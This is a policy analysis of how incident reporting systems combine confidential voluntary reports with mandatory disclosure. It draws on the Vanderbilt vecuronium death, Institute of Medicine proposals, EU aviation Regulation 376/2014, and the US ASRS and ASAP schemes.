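# Combining confidential safety reporting with mandatory disclosure and public accountability, from aviation and medicine to AI

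## What are the reporting streams, and why would anyone combine them?

Incident reporting means telling someone beyond those directly involved that something has gone wrong, or nearly has, so that they can act on it. Airlines, hospitals, nuclear plants and drug makers all do it in some form. Here, an incident is an event that caused harm or broke a safety limit, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not.

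Safety reports usually take one of two routes. Under mandatory reporting, the law requires an organisation to tell an authority about defined events by a deadline. Under voluntary confidential reporting, a person chooses to tell a body that knows their identity and protects it. European aviation law (EU Regulation 376/2014) provides for both. At least one proposal for AI incidents, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, would add a third route for the general public. The example of a hospital drug error shows why an industry might need more than one route.

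### One drug error, caught and then not caught

Hospitals stock neuromuscular blockers, drugs that paralyse the muscles, including those used for breathing. They are for patients on ventilators. A patient who is given one without a ventilator stops breathing while fully conscious.

Koczmara and Jelincic, in *Neuromuscular blocking agents*, retell a case from an emergency department. A nurse went to the medication refrigerator for epoetin, an anaemia drug, and picked up pancuronium, a paralysing drug, by mistake. She noticed the error while preparing the dose and corrected it, but didn't report it. Later a co-worker took pancuronium from the same refrigerator by mistake and gave it to a patient.

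The first nurse could have told her manager, who could have moved the vials that afternoon, or a confidential body, which could have warned other hospitals. ISMP Canada, a medication safety organisation, takes such reports, guarantees confidentiality and respects the reporter's wishes about how much detail is published. Its bulletin *Neuromuscular Blocking Agents* warned the whole country about a mix-up in which a pharmacy technician sent an emergency department two vials of the paralysing drug vecuronium instead of an antiviral, but gave the location only as "a Canadian general hospital". A law about death and serious injury would not have covered either near miss, and there was no injured patient to inform.

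On 26 December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville made much the same error, and her patient died of it the next day. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider in Wake of Another Tragic Neuromuscular* describes the steps. The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, went to fetch Versed, a sedative, for 75-year-old Charlene Murphey, who was anxious about a scan. Vaught typed "VE" into an automated drug cabinet, but the cabinet was searching by generic name, so Versed did not come up. She switched to an override mode, typed "VE" again and took the first result, vecuronium. She read the mixing directions on the back of the vial but not the name on the front.

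Vaught's colleagues knew within hours. She told federal inspectors that she had gone straight to the doctors in the patient's room and said it was her mistake, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018). The hospital told the Tennessee television station WBIR that it had disclosed the error to the family as soon as it had confirmed it.

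The hospital then did not report the error to state or federal regulators, although the law required it to, and it settled with the family on terms that barred them from discussing the death in public, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*. KFF Health News reports that the hospital told the county medical examiner the death was "natural" and never mentioned vecuronium, while WBIR reports that a doctor dismissed any medication error as "hearsay". The examiner's office did not investigate. Regulators learned of the error from an anonymous tip, which a timeline in teaching material from UTCLE, a provider of legal education, dates to 3 October 2018. The public learned of it from the news coverage that followed the inspection.

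By 1 March 2018 the hospital had removed vecuronium from the list of drugs that nurses could get by override. But the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which runs a confidential US programme for reporting medication errors, published its analysis only in January 2019, after the national news had exposed the case. It had seen many of the same weaknesses in other hospitals, so those hospitals went about a year without a warning they could have used. The two largest makers of drug-dispensing cabinets have since taken up the institute's recommendations, and after one update, typing two letters no longer brings up a list of drugs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Nurse convicted in patient's death turns fatal drug error into a cautionary* (2026).

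In 2022, a jury convicted Vaught of negligent homicide and neglect of an impaired adult. The hospital received no punishment, although an investigator testified that the state health department thought the hospital bore a "heavy burden of responsibility".

### Four things that people call confidentiality

Arguments about reporting tend to go wrong because "confidential" can mean several different promises, and a system can make one without making the others.

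A report is anonymous if no one knows the reporter's name, and confidential if the people who receive it know the name but protect it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for US aviation, refuses anonymous reports because its analysts may need to ask the pilot questions. They remove the identifying details afterwards. MedMARx, a US system for medication errors that began in 1998, let hospital staff report without giving their names and used a code number in place of the hospital's name. Both descriptions come from the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), which strongly influenced this debate in American medicine. Anonymity protects reporters better, but it makes it hard to get details missing from their reports.

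Protection from punishment is separate from confidentiality and does not require it. After the Vaught case, Kentucky's legislature voted unanimously to give health workers immunity for mistakes on the job, in a bill that became law in 2024. The immunity applies even if everyone knows who made the mistake. The Aviation Safety Action Programs, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began in 1997, work similarly. Airline employees' reports to the airline and the FAA identify the pilot and the flight, so any leniency has to come from a rule about punishment.

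Reports can also be kept secret from the public. In 1999 Florida's hospitals had to report to the state, but the state could not release anything that identified a hospital or a patient. It published only a statewide summary, so people choosing a hospital could not find out which ones had the problems the regulator knew about.

Some schemes also withhold information from the regulator. The FAA originally ran ASRS itself, and the scheme moved to NASA because pilots were reluctant to report incidents to the agency that could act against them. ASRS still alerts the FAA to hazards, sometimes after a single report, but withholds the reporter's identity. MedMARx did not share its information with the drug regulator at all.

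The Vanderbilt case looks odd compared with these. The public and regulators did not know about the error for months, which is about as much secrecy as any system offers. That secrecy protected the hospital, but the nurse, who had admitted the error immediately, had no protection.

### Learning and accountability pull apart

People collect incident reports for two purposes. The first is to learn how things go wrong so that other organisations can avoid the same failures. The second is to hold organisations accountable when they hurt someone, and to make sure they fix the cause.

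Learning from errors requires many detailed reports. Few errors cause serious harm, so a system that collects only reports of deaths misses most of the warnings. Rare errors also look like bad luck to the staff of any one hospital. According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, the state's health care facilities filed 154 reports of medication errors involving paralysing drugs between June 2004 and March 2009, and 37% of them were wrong-drug errors. Presumably very few hospitals saw enough of those to notice a pattern. The useful part of such a report is the account of what happened, from someone who was there and has little to gain by giving it.

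Accountability requires far fewer reports, but it needs the organisation's name, a clear definition of what counts, and a recipient with the power to inspect and penalise. These requirements make frontline workers hesitate to report. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the US and argue that systems serving both goals are rare for this reason. They give the example of a voluntary scheme in which companies report directly to a regulator, and argue that companies will stop reporting if the regulator can fine them for what they report. They suggest building separate systems, each with one goal.

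Plenty of testimony suggests that fear suppresses reports, though it is unclear by how much. Pilots would not report to the FAA. In Relias Media's *Mandatory reporting proposal is scaring risk managers*, a Florida hospital administrator, Leilani Kicklighter, worries that a plaintiff's lawyer could obtain a hospital's own analysis of an error and use it in court. A nursing consultant who trained with Vaught told The Philadelphia Inquirer that lawyers advise health workers in her position not to talk.

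None of this measures the effect, and the counts that the Institute of Medicine gathered show no simple pattern. New York's mandatory programme received about 20,000 reports a year. A leading voluntary programme for medication errors had received about 3,000 in total since 1993, while ASRS, also voluntary, received more than 30,000 a year. Colorado's state programme received 17 reports in its first two years and more than 1,000 ten years later. These programmes cover such different events that comparing them proves little about whether mandatory or voluntary reporting draws more reports. The counts do suggest that a promise of confidentiality isn't enough by itself to attract many reports. The institute thought that clear definitions, feedback and reporters' belief that their reports are used also mattered.

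Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether anyone has acted. ASRS has no enforcement powers, and it avoids recommending particular fixes so that reporters will continue to see it as neutral. By 1999 it had been warning the FAA and the industry about problems with aircraft call signs throughout its 23-year history, and no agency had found a permanent solution. ASRS at least publishes its warnings, whereas outsiders don't know what to ask about when reports stay inside an organisation.

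### What the Institute of Medicine recommended

The institute, which advises the US government on health, proposed replacing a single channel for both jobs with two systems run by different bodies. It recommended a nationwide mandatory system for reporting adverse events (injuries caused by medical care) that end in death or serious harm. State governments would collect the reports in a standard format, from hospitals at first and later from other providers. If a state declined, the federal health department would collect them instead. The institute also wanted to encourage voluntary reporting of lesser injuries and near misses, with legal protection so that nobody could obtain those reports for a lawsuit.

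The Institute of Medicine argued that mandatory reporting assures the public that someone investigates the worst errors, and that the prospect of penalties and exposure gives hospitals a reason to improve safety before a serious error happens. It also thought that if every hospital had to spend something on safety, those that invested in it wouldn't be at a disadvantage to those that otherwise wouldn't. Apart from these practical benefits, it held that the public has a right to know about unsafe conditions, and that when a patient has died, hospitals' requests for confidentiality and protection from liability "seem inappropriate in this context". It wanted the results of analysing individual reports to be public.

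It deliberately kept the compulsory list short because reports are expensive to analyse, even more than to collect, and a report that nobody follows up may do damage by convincing staff that reporting wastes their time. State programmes at the time responded reasonably well to single events, but few pooled their data or looked for trends, mostly for lack of money.

The institute was more cautious about voluntary reporting than its reputation suggests. It considered proposing a national medical version of ASRS but decided against it. Several medication reporting schemes already existed, the volume of reports might be overwhelming, the analysts would need expertise in everything from intensive care to home nursing, and nobody yet knew which design worked best.

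The obvious objection is that compulsory reporting would undermine voluntary reporting. Michael Cohen, president of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, argued within months that all error reporting should be voluntary, because voluntary reports give better information for reducing errors (Cohen (2000), *Why error reporting systems should be voluntary*). He is probably right about the information, since a hospital writing to its regulator about a death will choose its words with care. But a purely voluntary scheme cannot make a hospital report if it would rather say nothing. A harder problem for the Institute of Medicine's plan, which the institute itself reports, is that some experts consider all reporting ultimately voluntary because organisations can evade a duty to report, and Vanderbilt had such a duty but did not report.

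### What any combined system has to settle

If mandatory and confidential reporting are kept separate, someone has to decide which events belong in each. The institute's approach was to make hospitals report every serious adverse event, whether or not anyone had made an error, because deaths and grave injuries are easy to identify and hard to conceal. Investigators could identify any errors afterwards. Tennessee's licensing law, by contrast, required hospitals from 2009 to report only abuse, neglect and misappropriation, within seven business days. It defined neglect as failing to provide the goods and services necessary to avoid physical harm. Federal inspectors treated picking up the wrong vial as neglect, while the hospital replied that it was seeking further guidance from the state on which events were reportable. When the duty to report depends on a judgement of fault, the organisation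 with the most to lose makes that judgement, at least at first.

It also matters who receives a report and what the law protects. Pilots would tell NASA things they would not tell the FAA, but NASA could not order a repair. A promise of protection might cover the reporter's name, the report itself or the hospital's analysis of what went wrong, and it might lapse when the document is passed to someone else. In the late 1990s hospitals worried that an analysis would lose its legal protection once they shared it with the Joint Commission, the body that accredits them.

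Reporting programs can publish different amounts of what they collect. Around 1999, Florida was publishing its statewide summary, New York was planning to release the number of reports from each named hospital but not the reports themselves, and some other states posted information online only after taking official action against a facility.

Finally, someone must be able to check that the reports are complete and that they led to action. The Joint Commission destroyed hospitals' analyses of serious events after copying the required data into its own database, which reassured hospitals but left little for anyone else to examine. US workplace safety law instead requires employers to keep injury records on their premises in a standard form, which inspectors can ask to see. In Nashville the check was an anonymous tip, which came more than nine months after the death.

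## How does European aviation law run mandatory and voluntary reporting together?

European aviation law sends mandatory and voluntary reports through the same organisations, often into the same databases, and gives the people who make them the same protection. The rules are in *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which has applied since 15 November 2015. The Institute of Medicine, by contrast, wanted different bodies to run the two kinds of reporting.

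Under Article 1, the sole purpose of all this reporting is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to attribute blame or liability. That fits Wei and Heim's advice that each reporting system should have one goal. Public accounts of what an airline did wrong have to come from other sources, mainly accident investigations, which run under a separate law.

The regulation covers "occurrences", meaning safety-related events that endanger an aircraft or a person, or could if left uncorrected. Crashes and near misses both count.

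### Who has to report, and what

Article 4 puts the duty on individuals first. It applies to the captain, or the next in command if the captain can't report. It also covers air traffic controllers, airport safety staff, ground handlers, technicians who maintain navigation equipment, and people who design, build, repair or certify aircraft. They normally report to their employer, which must run a system for receiving the reports and pass them on to an authority. Tennessee's law put the duty on the hospital, whereas a European captain who fails to report breaks the law even if the airline would rather keep quiet.

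*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (European Commission, 2015) lists the events that must be reported, with separate lists for flying, maintenance, air traffic control, airports and ground handling, and light aircraft. Airline captains must report any rejected take-off, hard landings, bird strikes, fatigue that might affect the crew's work, and the discovery of a stowaway. Controllers must report events involving confused call signs, a hazard that ASRS in the US relied on voluntary reports to identify.

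Most entries describe what happened rather than whose fault it was, so the duty to report seldom depends on the kind of judgement that Tennessee's "neglect" required. Whether some entries apply can still be disputed, because they cover only events that endangered someone or could have done so.

Many of these events harm nobody. The mandatory list includes near collisions, which the Institute of Medicine's plan would have left to voluntary reporting. Whether a report is mandatory or voluntary depends on the type of event and the job of the person who saw it. Pilots of light aircraft have a shorter mandatory list, which includes a bird strike only if it damaged the aircraft or disabled an essential service.

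### What Article 5 leaves to choice

Voluntary reports cover any other hazard that someone notices, as well as anything reported by people who have no duty to report under Article 4. If an airliner leaves the gate without proper de-icing, the captain must report it, but a flight attendant who noticed the ice can usually choose whether to report it. A pilot may also report a confusing taxiway sign before anything has gone wrong.

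The previous EU directive did not require countries to have a voluntary reporting system, according to *Regulation 376/2014*, an entry on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary. Now every aviation organisation, every member state and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must have one.

Reporting is voluntary only for the person making the report. Once an airline has a voluntary report that may point to an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the details to the authority "in a timely manner", though there is no fixed deadline. Member states can require organisations to send every voluntary report. Unlike MedMARx, the European system gives the regulator access to reports and relies on limits on how it may use them.

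Article 5 also allows extra schemes, which can involve professional bodies and send reports somewhere other than the official authority. A country could therefore add a scheme like ASRS, but it would still have to run the standard system.

### One runway incursion, with its deadlines

Suppose that on Monday 2 March 2026 a baggage tractor drives onto a runway without permission, and the captain of an airliner about to land has to abandon the approach and climb away. Nobody is hurt. This is a runway incursion, meaning that an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be.

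Runway incursions are on the mandatory reporting lists for pilots, controllers, airport safety staff and ground handlers, so the authority can receive reports of the same event from several employers. This is useful when, for example, a vehicle enters a runway by mistake, because the controller can report what permission the driver had and the driver can explain why he turned where he did.

The captain has 72 hours from becoming aware of the event to report it, which gives her until Thursday 5 March, barring exceptional circumstances. If she waits until then, the airline has another 72 hours from learning of it, until Sunday 8 March, to report to the national authority. The authority might therefore not learn of the event for six days. Organisations that EASA has certified report to EASA instead. A member state cannot set a shorter deadline, such as 36 hours for reporters, according to Commission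 guidance in EASA's *How will Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 contribute to enhance aviation safety?*.

The airline must then analyse the event. If it finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority any preliminary results and its planned action within 30 days of the captain's report (by 4 April). It should send the final results, where the rules require them, as soon as it has them and "in principle" within three months (by 5 June). If the airline finds no risk, it does not have to send a follow-up unless the authority asks for the analysis.

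The airline must also carry out any fix it has decided on and check that it works. Here the fix is probably for the airport or the tractor driver's employer to make, and they have the same obligations. The authority can see all their analyses and must make sure an organisation does more if its response is inadequate.

### Where the reports go, and who may read them

Organisations and authorities must store mandatory and voluntary reports in databases, and Article 5 lets them use a single system for both. Each country must copy reports from its national database to the European Central Repository within 30 days of entering them. The Commission manages this repository, which holds occurrence reports from across the EU. Information about the analysis and follow-up must reach the repository within two months of being entered in the national database.

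The EU uses two kinds of de-identification, which limit what readers can learn from reports. Before a report enters a national database, staff must remove names, addresses and other personal details. The EU calls what remains "disidentified information", and it still includes the airline, the aircraft's registration and the call sign. "Anonymisation" also removes the organisation's name and anything else that might reveal who was involved.

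| Who | What they may see | Whose names |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's designated report handlers | The full report | The reporter and the organisation |
| The national aviation authority and accident investigators | Everything in the national database | The organisation |
| Aviation regulators and accident investigators across the EU | Everything in the repository | The organisation |
| "Interested parties" who apply | Only what their stated purpose strictly requires | Usually only their own organisation |
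| The public | A yearly safety review | Nobody |

Interested parties include manufacturers, airlines, airports, training schools, foreign aviation authorities and safety researchers. Individual pilots, controllers and engineers can also apply, but only for information about their own equipment, operations or field. The list does not include journalists, passengers or bereaved families. An official considers each application and cannot release anything about an ongoing investigation. Applicants never get direct access to the repository. Recipients may use the information only for the purpose they stated, and may not pass it on without written consent.

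Officials received only 86 requests from the regulation's start to the end of 2019 and refused six of them, according to the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2020).

Each member state must publish a safety review at least once a year, with anonymised totals from mandatory and voluntary reports, the trends it sees and the action it has taken. It may also publish individual anonymised reports. According to the law's preamble, reprinted in EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Occurrence Reporting* (2022), member states should take the need for confidentiality into account in their freedom of information rules.

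A passenger can therefore find out how many runway incursions a country recorded, if its review lists them separately, but not which airport had the most. The lawmakers intended this. The preamble rules out using the exchange of reports to compare safety performance, and under the old directive some countries had held data back from the repository because they feared such comparisons.

### Limits on use, and protection for reporters

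Under Article 15, authorities and organisations may not use or share the information to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose other than safety. But Article 16 leaves authorities free to take any action that safety requires, so they could order the airport to change its signs because of the captain's report.

Article 16 also protects reporters and the people mentioned in their reports. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of what a reporter disclosed, and nobody may use a report against these people in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. Governments may not bring proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent breaches that they know about only from a report. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or the most serious negligence.

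The ban on government proceedings does not override national criminal law or stop an injured passenger from suing. Member states may extend the protection to civil and criminal cases, but they don't have to, so European law does not rule out a prosecution like RaDonda Vaught's. Article 15 requires safety and judicial authorities to agree in advance on how to balance the needs of justice against the need to keep reports coming.

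Employers must write internal rules on just culture, the principle that staff are not punished for honest mistakes but are for gross negligence and wilful violations. Each country must also designate a body to enforce the protections and hear complaints from staff.

### Why accident findings are public

A different law, Regulation 996/2010, governs investigations of accidents and serious incidents, which are events that nearly became accidents. Each country has a permanent authority to investigate them. According to EASA's summary of the rules, this authority asks EASA and the aviation authorities concerned for comments and then publishes a final report, but drafts and other sensitive records are not made public. The final reports also go into the repository.

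Investigators can publish because they depend less on goodwill than reporting systems do. A crash leaves wreckage, flight recordings and often casualties, and the public already knows that it happened, whereas the only evidence of a near miss may be the memories of the people who were there. The preamble to Regulation 376/2014 defends confidentiality on the ground that reporting depends on "a relationship of trust" between the reporter and whoever collects the report. Hundreds of thousands of reports also reach the repository every year, too many for each to get a full public investigation.

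The closed system connects to the open one through investigators, who have full access to their national database, partly so that they can decide which incidents to investigate. If they treated the runway incursion above as a serious incident, the public would get a detailed account of what happened to that flight; otherwise, the incursion would only be counted in a yearly total.

The weak point of this arrangement is that an airport could have a dozen reported runway incursions without a crash, and outsiders would not know. They have to trust the authority to notice the pattern and make the airport fix the problem. Closed reporting is much easier to defend if authorities do this well, but there is little evidence that they do.

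### What the Commission's evaluation found

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) covers the years 2015 to 2019. The Commission had proposed the law it was evaluating, but an outside consultancy, Ramboll, did the supporting study. Ramboll surveyed 99 people and organisations, conducted about 40 interviews, attended three workshops and considered 198 responses to a public consultation. It also used figures from 2009 to 2015 to forecast what would have happened without the regulation, and compared this forecast with what happened.

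The survey sample was skewed towards the people who run the system. National authorities supplied 34 of the 99 responses, and no airport operator or judicial authority answered.

The clearest result is that reporting grew, from just over 200,000 reports received by the repository in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019. The total it held rose from about 1.13 million at the end of 2014 to 2.55 million in 2019. Growth in air traffic would have produced some of this, but the increase was larger than Ramboll's forecast, which allowed for traffic. Accident rates fell over the same period, so the extra reports probably don't mean flying became more dangerous. Some presumably came from organisations, such as ground handling companies, that had to set up reporting systems for the first time, rather than from people becoming more willing to report.

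Reports also became about 10% more complete. Completeness measures how often people filled in the required fields, not whether what they wrote was accurate or useful.

The figures can't settle Michael Cohen's dispute with the Institute of Medicine over whether mandatory reporting is a mistake. That would require knowing what happened to voluntary reports when mandatory ones increased, and the repository offers no easy way to tell them apart. The Commission writes that most member states don't distinguish the two in their databases, but the only basis in its footnote is that 14 of 39 participants at a workshop said so of their own country. Some organisations also admitted that they had no voluntary system, although the law requires one.

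Nobody knows how many events go unreported. Of 71 survey respondents, 45 believed that the system collected all the occurrences it should, and 41 that it gave a complete and clear picture of the risks. National authorities accepted that they were probably missing some events but thought their picture was adequate. Industry representatives, who are in a better position to know, said that not everything gets reported. The reports could be checked against the data that airlines record automatically on their flights, but the regulation does not cover that kind of monitoring.

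Protection for reporters was uneven. The Commission found that 11 member states had not designated a body to enforce just culture, and it opened infringement cases. Only 4 of 31 participants at the industry workshop knew that their country had such a body, although most respondents to the public consultation said they were aware of theirs. Only seven countries had any arrangement with their judicial authorities, and some of these arrangements left out important details. Some workshop participants described cases of employers acting directly against just culture principles.

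Removing names has limits too, because colleagues in a small company can often work out who was involved from the circumstances, and staff sometimes enter personal data into the databases by mistake. Even so, the Commission found no sign that anyone had used the repository's data for purposes other than safety.

The findings about follow-up are more worrying. At the industry workshop, 23 of 25 representatives said it was unclear what happens to reports after they reach the authorities. Authorities said collecting and processing reports left little time to analyse them. Countries sometimes uploaded reports that concerned another country without telling that country. Accident investigators worried that organisations would report accidents and serious incidents only under Regulation 376/2014, without the separate notification that Regulation 996/2010 requires.

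The Commission thought that the lack of feedback was making people less motivated to report, much as the Institute of Medicine had warned. A public record of what each authority did about the hazards reported to it would put some pressure on that authority. The yearly reviews must include the action taken, but the organisations' names are removed, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the action dealt with the problem.

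It isn't clear that the regulation has prevented accidents. The Commission reports that the accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect, whereas Ramboll's model predicted a roughly constant rate without it. But many other safety measures were in place at the same time, and the Commission admits it could not separate their effects. Its conclusion that the regulation "has to some extent contributed" is plausible but unproven.

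### Changes since the evaluation

The repository moved to new software in October 2020, and its management passed from the Commission's research centre to EASA. The Commission hoped this would help countries alert each other. Since January 2023, the EU has also had detailed arrangements for a common European method of rating the risk of each occurrence, which should help authorities find the urgent reports among the routine ones. In January 2026, the EU amended its airworthiness rules on occurrence reporting (EASA, 2026).

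The largest recent change concerns drones. The regulation covers drones whose design needs a certificate or declaration. It covers other drones only if someone dies or is seriously injured, or if the event also involves a crewed aircraft. But the original event lists dealt mainly with crewed aviation.

On 4 May 2026 the Commission proposed an amendment to the lists, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation. The draft added events for drone operators and for organisations working in U-space, the EU's system for managing low-altitude drone traffic (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation establishing UAS-specific safety occurrences*, 2026). The Commission has since published an amendment as Implementing Regulation 2026/1821, according to Cyviation's *EU extends mandatory incident reporting*.

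Cyviation also says that the new rules add information security events to the mandatory list for the first time. The 2021 evaluation had argued that existing entries, such as failures of air traffic security systems, could already cover cyberattacks. The amendment may therefore clarify an existing duty for some organisations rather than create a new one.

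## Which aviation events lose the protection given to reporters?

Every aviation reporting scheme excludes some events or conduct from its protection. These exclusions determine when an investigator, regulator or employer can act on a report with the reporter's name attached. Some are based on outcome and apply when someone is badly hurt or an aircraft is seriously damaged. Others are based on conduct and apply when the reporter has done something inexcusable. NASA's ASRS has both kinds, while European law and the programmes that US airlines run with the FAA mainly use exclusions based on conduct.

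### Confidentiality and the waiver

Pilots who report to ASRS get confidentiality and may also get a waiver that spares them a penalty. They can lose the waiver but keep the confidentiality.

Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), advisory circular AC 00-46F, the FAA will not ask NASA for anything that might identify the people in a report, and NASA will not hand it over. A binding regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, also forbids the FAA to use a report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement. According to the FAA, nobody has breached this confidentiality since NASA took over the system.

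The waiver matters when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, for instance from an air traffic controller. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot lacks the necessary qualifications or competence;
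- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in any enforcement action during the previous five years; and
- the pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew of it or should have known.

The proof of filing is a strip on the report form that carries the pilot's name. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it and keeps no copy, so afterwards only the pilot can show who filed the report.

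A pilot who broke a rule on purpose, or who filed too late, loses only the waiver. NASA still removes the pilot's name, and the FAA still can't use the report. If the FAA has no other source, it may never find out who was responsible.

Pilots lose both protections for accidents and crimes. NASA sends accident reports to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, and sends reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department. It leaves the names in both. NASA tells people not to submit either kind of report, and lists hijacking, bomb threats and drug running as examples of crimes.

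### Where accidents go instead

NASA can turn accident reports away because the law already requires the aircraft's operator to report accidents. Under Part 830 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988), the operator must notify the NTSB immediately and give the captain's name if it is available. The operator must also preserve the wreckage and records, and file a written report within 10 days. Every crew member who is physically able must attach a statement of what happened, so the pilots still give their account, but to an investigator and under their own names.

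For this purpose, an accident is an event in which someone dies or suffers serious injury, or the aircraft suffers substantial damage, between the time the first person boards for a flight and the time the last one leaves. A broken wrist is a serious injury, but a simple fracture of a finger is not. Damage that affects only the landing gear or wingtips isn't substantial. The FAA's circular doesn't define "accident", but presumably uses the word in the same sense.

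Part 830 also requires immediate notice of some events that are not accidents, including a fire in flight, an airliner landing on a taxiway, and a runway incursion in which a crew has to act at once to avoid a collision. An American airline would probably have had to tell the NTSB immediately about the baggage tractor in the earlier example, whereas the European captain and her airline together had up to six days to report it.

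The ASRS exclusions don't mention these events, so the captain could still report to NASA and qualify for a waiver. A regulator can require an airline to report an event without taking protection away from the pilot.

### A committee that can refuse a report

Employees of many US airlines can also report through an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which a committee decides whether to accept each report. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (AC 120-66C, 2020), the committee has a company manager, an FAA inspector and, where there is one, an employee representative. They decide by consensus, so all of them must be able to accept the result, even if it isn't their first choice. If they can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA inspector decides. A 2018 law requires the committee to presume that a report qualifies unless they find a reason to exclude it.

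When the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee, although the committee can require retraining. The committee must exclude a report if the violation was reckless, meaning that it showed gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it. It must also exclude intentional violations, in which the person knew the rules forbade the conduct, with a narrow exception for emergencies in flight. The previous guidance, from 2002, used the single phrase "intentional disregard for safety". The remaining exclusions include what the FAA calls the "Big Five": criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification.

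The consequences depend on why the report was excluded. In a Big Five case, the FAA can use the whole report as evidence, along with the committee's interviews, and may pass it to the police. The airline can use it to discipline the employee. For other reckless or intentional violations, the FAA gets basic facts, such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation. It can use these to start an investigation but has to find its own evidence. Neither the FAA nor the airline may punish anyone on the basis of the report itself in these cases.

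Accidents are not on the list of exclusions. The FAA plans to revise the circular by January 2027 so that a corporation can cover all its employees under one agreement, but its notice of the plan, *Expansion of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) to Support Corporate Safety Management* (2026), does not change the exclusions.

### Europe's two exceptions

Article 16(10) of the European Union's Regulation 376/2014 lifts the regulation's limits on punishing people in two situations. One is wilful misconduct, which the regulation does not define. The other is a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk", combined with a profound failure to take the care that the circumstances evidently required. That failure must also have caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised aviation safety. Someone can therefore lose protection without a crash. A crash alone does not remove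 protection, and people who report accidents get the same protection as people who report near misses.

Article 16(10) affects punishment but not de-identification. Even in wilful misconduct cases, staff must keep the pilot's name out of the national database.

Some conduct is only partly protected. The ban on government proceedings covers only unpremeditated or inadvertent breaches. If a pilot planned a breach that wasn't serious enough to count as wilful misconduct, the government could bring proceedings, but it couldn't use the report against the pilot in a disciplinary or administrative case. Member states may apply the ban on proceedings without the two exceptions.

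### Four cases under three schemes

Suppose that four airline captains each report promptly and have clean records:

- The first enters the wrong altitude into the autopilot and climbs 1,000 feet too high. A controller notices, and nobody gets hurt.
- The second is running late and skips a checklist that he knows is compulsory.
- The third flies after drinking.
- The fourth makes the same kind of slip as the first, but while descending towards high ground. The aircraft hits some trees, and a passenger breaks a leg.

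| Case | ASRS | ASAP | Regulation 376/2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude slip | Keeps confidentiality and gets the waiver | Committee accepts the report | Keeps protection |
| Skipped checklist | Keeps confidentiality but gets no waiver | Committee excludes the report; the FAA may investigate but not use it as evidence | Depends on whether this is wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk |
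| Flight after drinking | Probably loses both | Committee excludes the report; the FAA, the police and the airline may use all of it | Almost certainly loses protection from punishment |
| Slip that ends in a crash | Loses both | Committee may accept the report | Keeps protection, but prosecutors may act under national criminal law |

All three schemes are lenient about the altitude slip, but they treat the controller's report differently. In the US, that report gives the FAA an independent source, so under ASRS the captain may get a violation on her record, though no penalty. In Europe, Regulation 376/2014 also covers the controller's report, so the protection extends to the captain mentioned in it.

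The schemes differ most on the checklist case. Under ASAP, the captain is in a worse position if he also recorded the checklist as complete, because that is falsification. The FAA's 2002 guidance gave the example of a first officer who falsely reported that he had finished the exterior inspection. He had not checked the top of the wing for ice, and the flight ended in an emergency landing. If the event is on the European mandatory list, a European captain breaks the law by not reporting it, but he can't be sure beforehand that he will be protected if he reports. An American captain can choose not to report to ASRS or ASAP.

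The ASRS circular doesn't mention alcohol, but flying an airliner while drunk is a federal crime in the US, so NASA would presumably forward the report with the captain's name. European law has no specific exclusion for alcohol either, but drinking before a flight looks like disregard of an obvious risk and seriously compromises safety even if the aircraft lands normally.

### Does excluding accidents punish bad luck?

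The first and fourth captains made the same kind of mistake, but ASRS offers a waiver only to the one who was lucky. A captain who deserves less sympathy because he took a reckless risk also keeps his confidentiality, as long as no accident results and he has committed no crime.

The FAA and its auditors argued about this after a contract mechanic died in El Paso, Texas, on 16 January 2006. The mechanic was looking for an engine oil leak while two pilots ran the engine. Within 24 hours, the pilots asked for the accident to be included in their airline's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), and the program's committee accepted it. An FAA inspector thought the pilots had been reckless to run the engine at high power at the passenger gate, and complained.

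The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009) recommended excluding accidents from ASAP, as ASRS does. ASAP exists to collect information that might otherwise stay hidden, whereas the FAA and the NTSB investigate accidents anyway. The FAA refused, replying that NTSB investigations often take several years and that employees might be more candid in an ASAP report, written within a day for a programme they trust, than in an interview with an investigator. The Office of Inspector General answered that aviation professionals would understand their responsibility to be candid, and that NTSB teams usually reach the scene within hours.

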